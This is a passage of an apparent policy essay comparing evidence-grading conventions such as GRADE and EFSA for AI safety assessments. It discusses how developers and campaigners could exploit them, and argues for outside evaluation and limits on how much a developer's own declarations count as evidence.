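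Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It sets out ten principles for managing AI agents and warns that the evidence behind them varies considerably in maturity. A rating for each principle would be more useful to readers than this general warning. The agenda also calls for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with gradual release "as in clinical trials". Such trials would probably improve AI assessments more than a new grading scale would.

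Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands, which is closer to EFSA's approach. They also require assessors to log their reasoning, so a reader can trace a probability back to the argument for it.

Other researchers have already invented scales that are hard to compare. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates 40 capabilities of AI agent products and separately grades the evidence for each rating. Its E1 means the only evidence is documentation or a declaration by the developer. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, E1 means direct evidence and E4 means background evidence. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) uses E-levels for how well test results apply outside the test, and puts evaluations in realistic conditions at E3. An official who read that a safeguard had "E1 evidence" could conclude that the evidence was very weak or the best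 available. Using GRADE's four words would at least avoid this confusion.

### How developers and campaigners could misuse the conventions

A developer that grades its own product under GRADE has a reason to do little research. With few studies, the certainty rating for any harm stays very low, and the company can truthfully announce that there is only "very low certainty evidence" that its agent causes losses. A campaigner can truthfully use the same lack of studies to say this about the evidence that the agent is safe. A regulator should insist that developers publish any such rating for both harm and safety.

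*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that industries have delayed regulation before by demanding strong evidence, over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. It argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks. This would weaken the incentive to avoid research, since a company couldn't keep a rating low by keeping its records private.

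Developers can also choose a flattering comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes claims that a system is "at least as safe as" the previous version. If the tests can't detect a 5% rise in failures, ten successive versions could each pass even though the last fails 63% more often than the original. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline would make this drift easier to detect.

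The definition of the event is easier to exploit under EFSA's convention. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that harm can look improbable in one interaction and much more probable over a year. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm on each task, and customers give it three million independent tasks a year, the developer can report a probability of 0.0001% per task while a campaigner reports 95% per year. Both figures are correct, so the decision-maker has to fix the period and the number of users before anyone gives a probability.

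Either end of a range can also be quoted selectively. For the catastrophe claim, a developer could quote "as low as 0.01%" and a campaigner "up to 20%". Printing both ends together makes this harder, but a developer can still narrow the range by assuming away the main danger, such as customers not following its safety instructions.

The combined designs also have loopholes. A developer rating separate inputs could list ten well-studied steps and leave out the one that nobody has studied. It could also pick a default margin that looks strict but misses the danger, such as a low spending limit for each agent with no limit on the number of agents. A campaigner could demand one margin for old tests, another for artificial tests and a third for unknown faults. If each margin is a factor of 10, the limit falls by a factor of 1,000, and no developer could meet it. An outside panel should therefore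 choose the inputs and margins before it knows how a particular product will score.

Averages can also hide a weak point. The *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic a C+ overall, with an A- for governance and accountability and a D for existential safety. OpenAI got a C overall, with an F for existential safety. GRADE uses the lowest rating among the critical outcomes, so by that rule the overall grades would be no higher than D for Anthropic and F for OpenAI. The index grades companies, not evidence, but its reviewers found that companies usually don't explain how a test relates to the risk it is supposed to measure, which matters for both conventions.

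Outside testing would remove some of these opportunities. The United Nations panel found that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. The UK's AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluators avoid conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test. The institute is an outside evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument is sound, because a developer that chooses which risks to test can get good results without falsifying anything.

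A simpler protection is to limit how much a developer's word counts as evidence. In *AgentStripes*, the source of the supporting quotation determines the evidence level, so a declaration gets E1 however convincing the judges find it, while program code or configuration gets E2. A safeguard that the product offers but doesn't switch on can score at most 1 out of 3 for quality. Regulators could add a similar rule to either convention, so that a developer's unsupported statement could neither raise a GRADE rating nor narrow an EFSA range.
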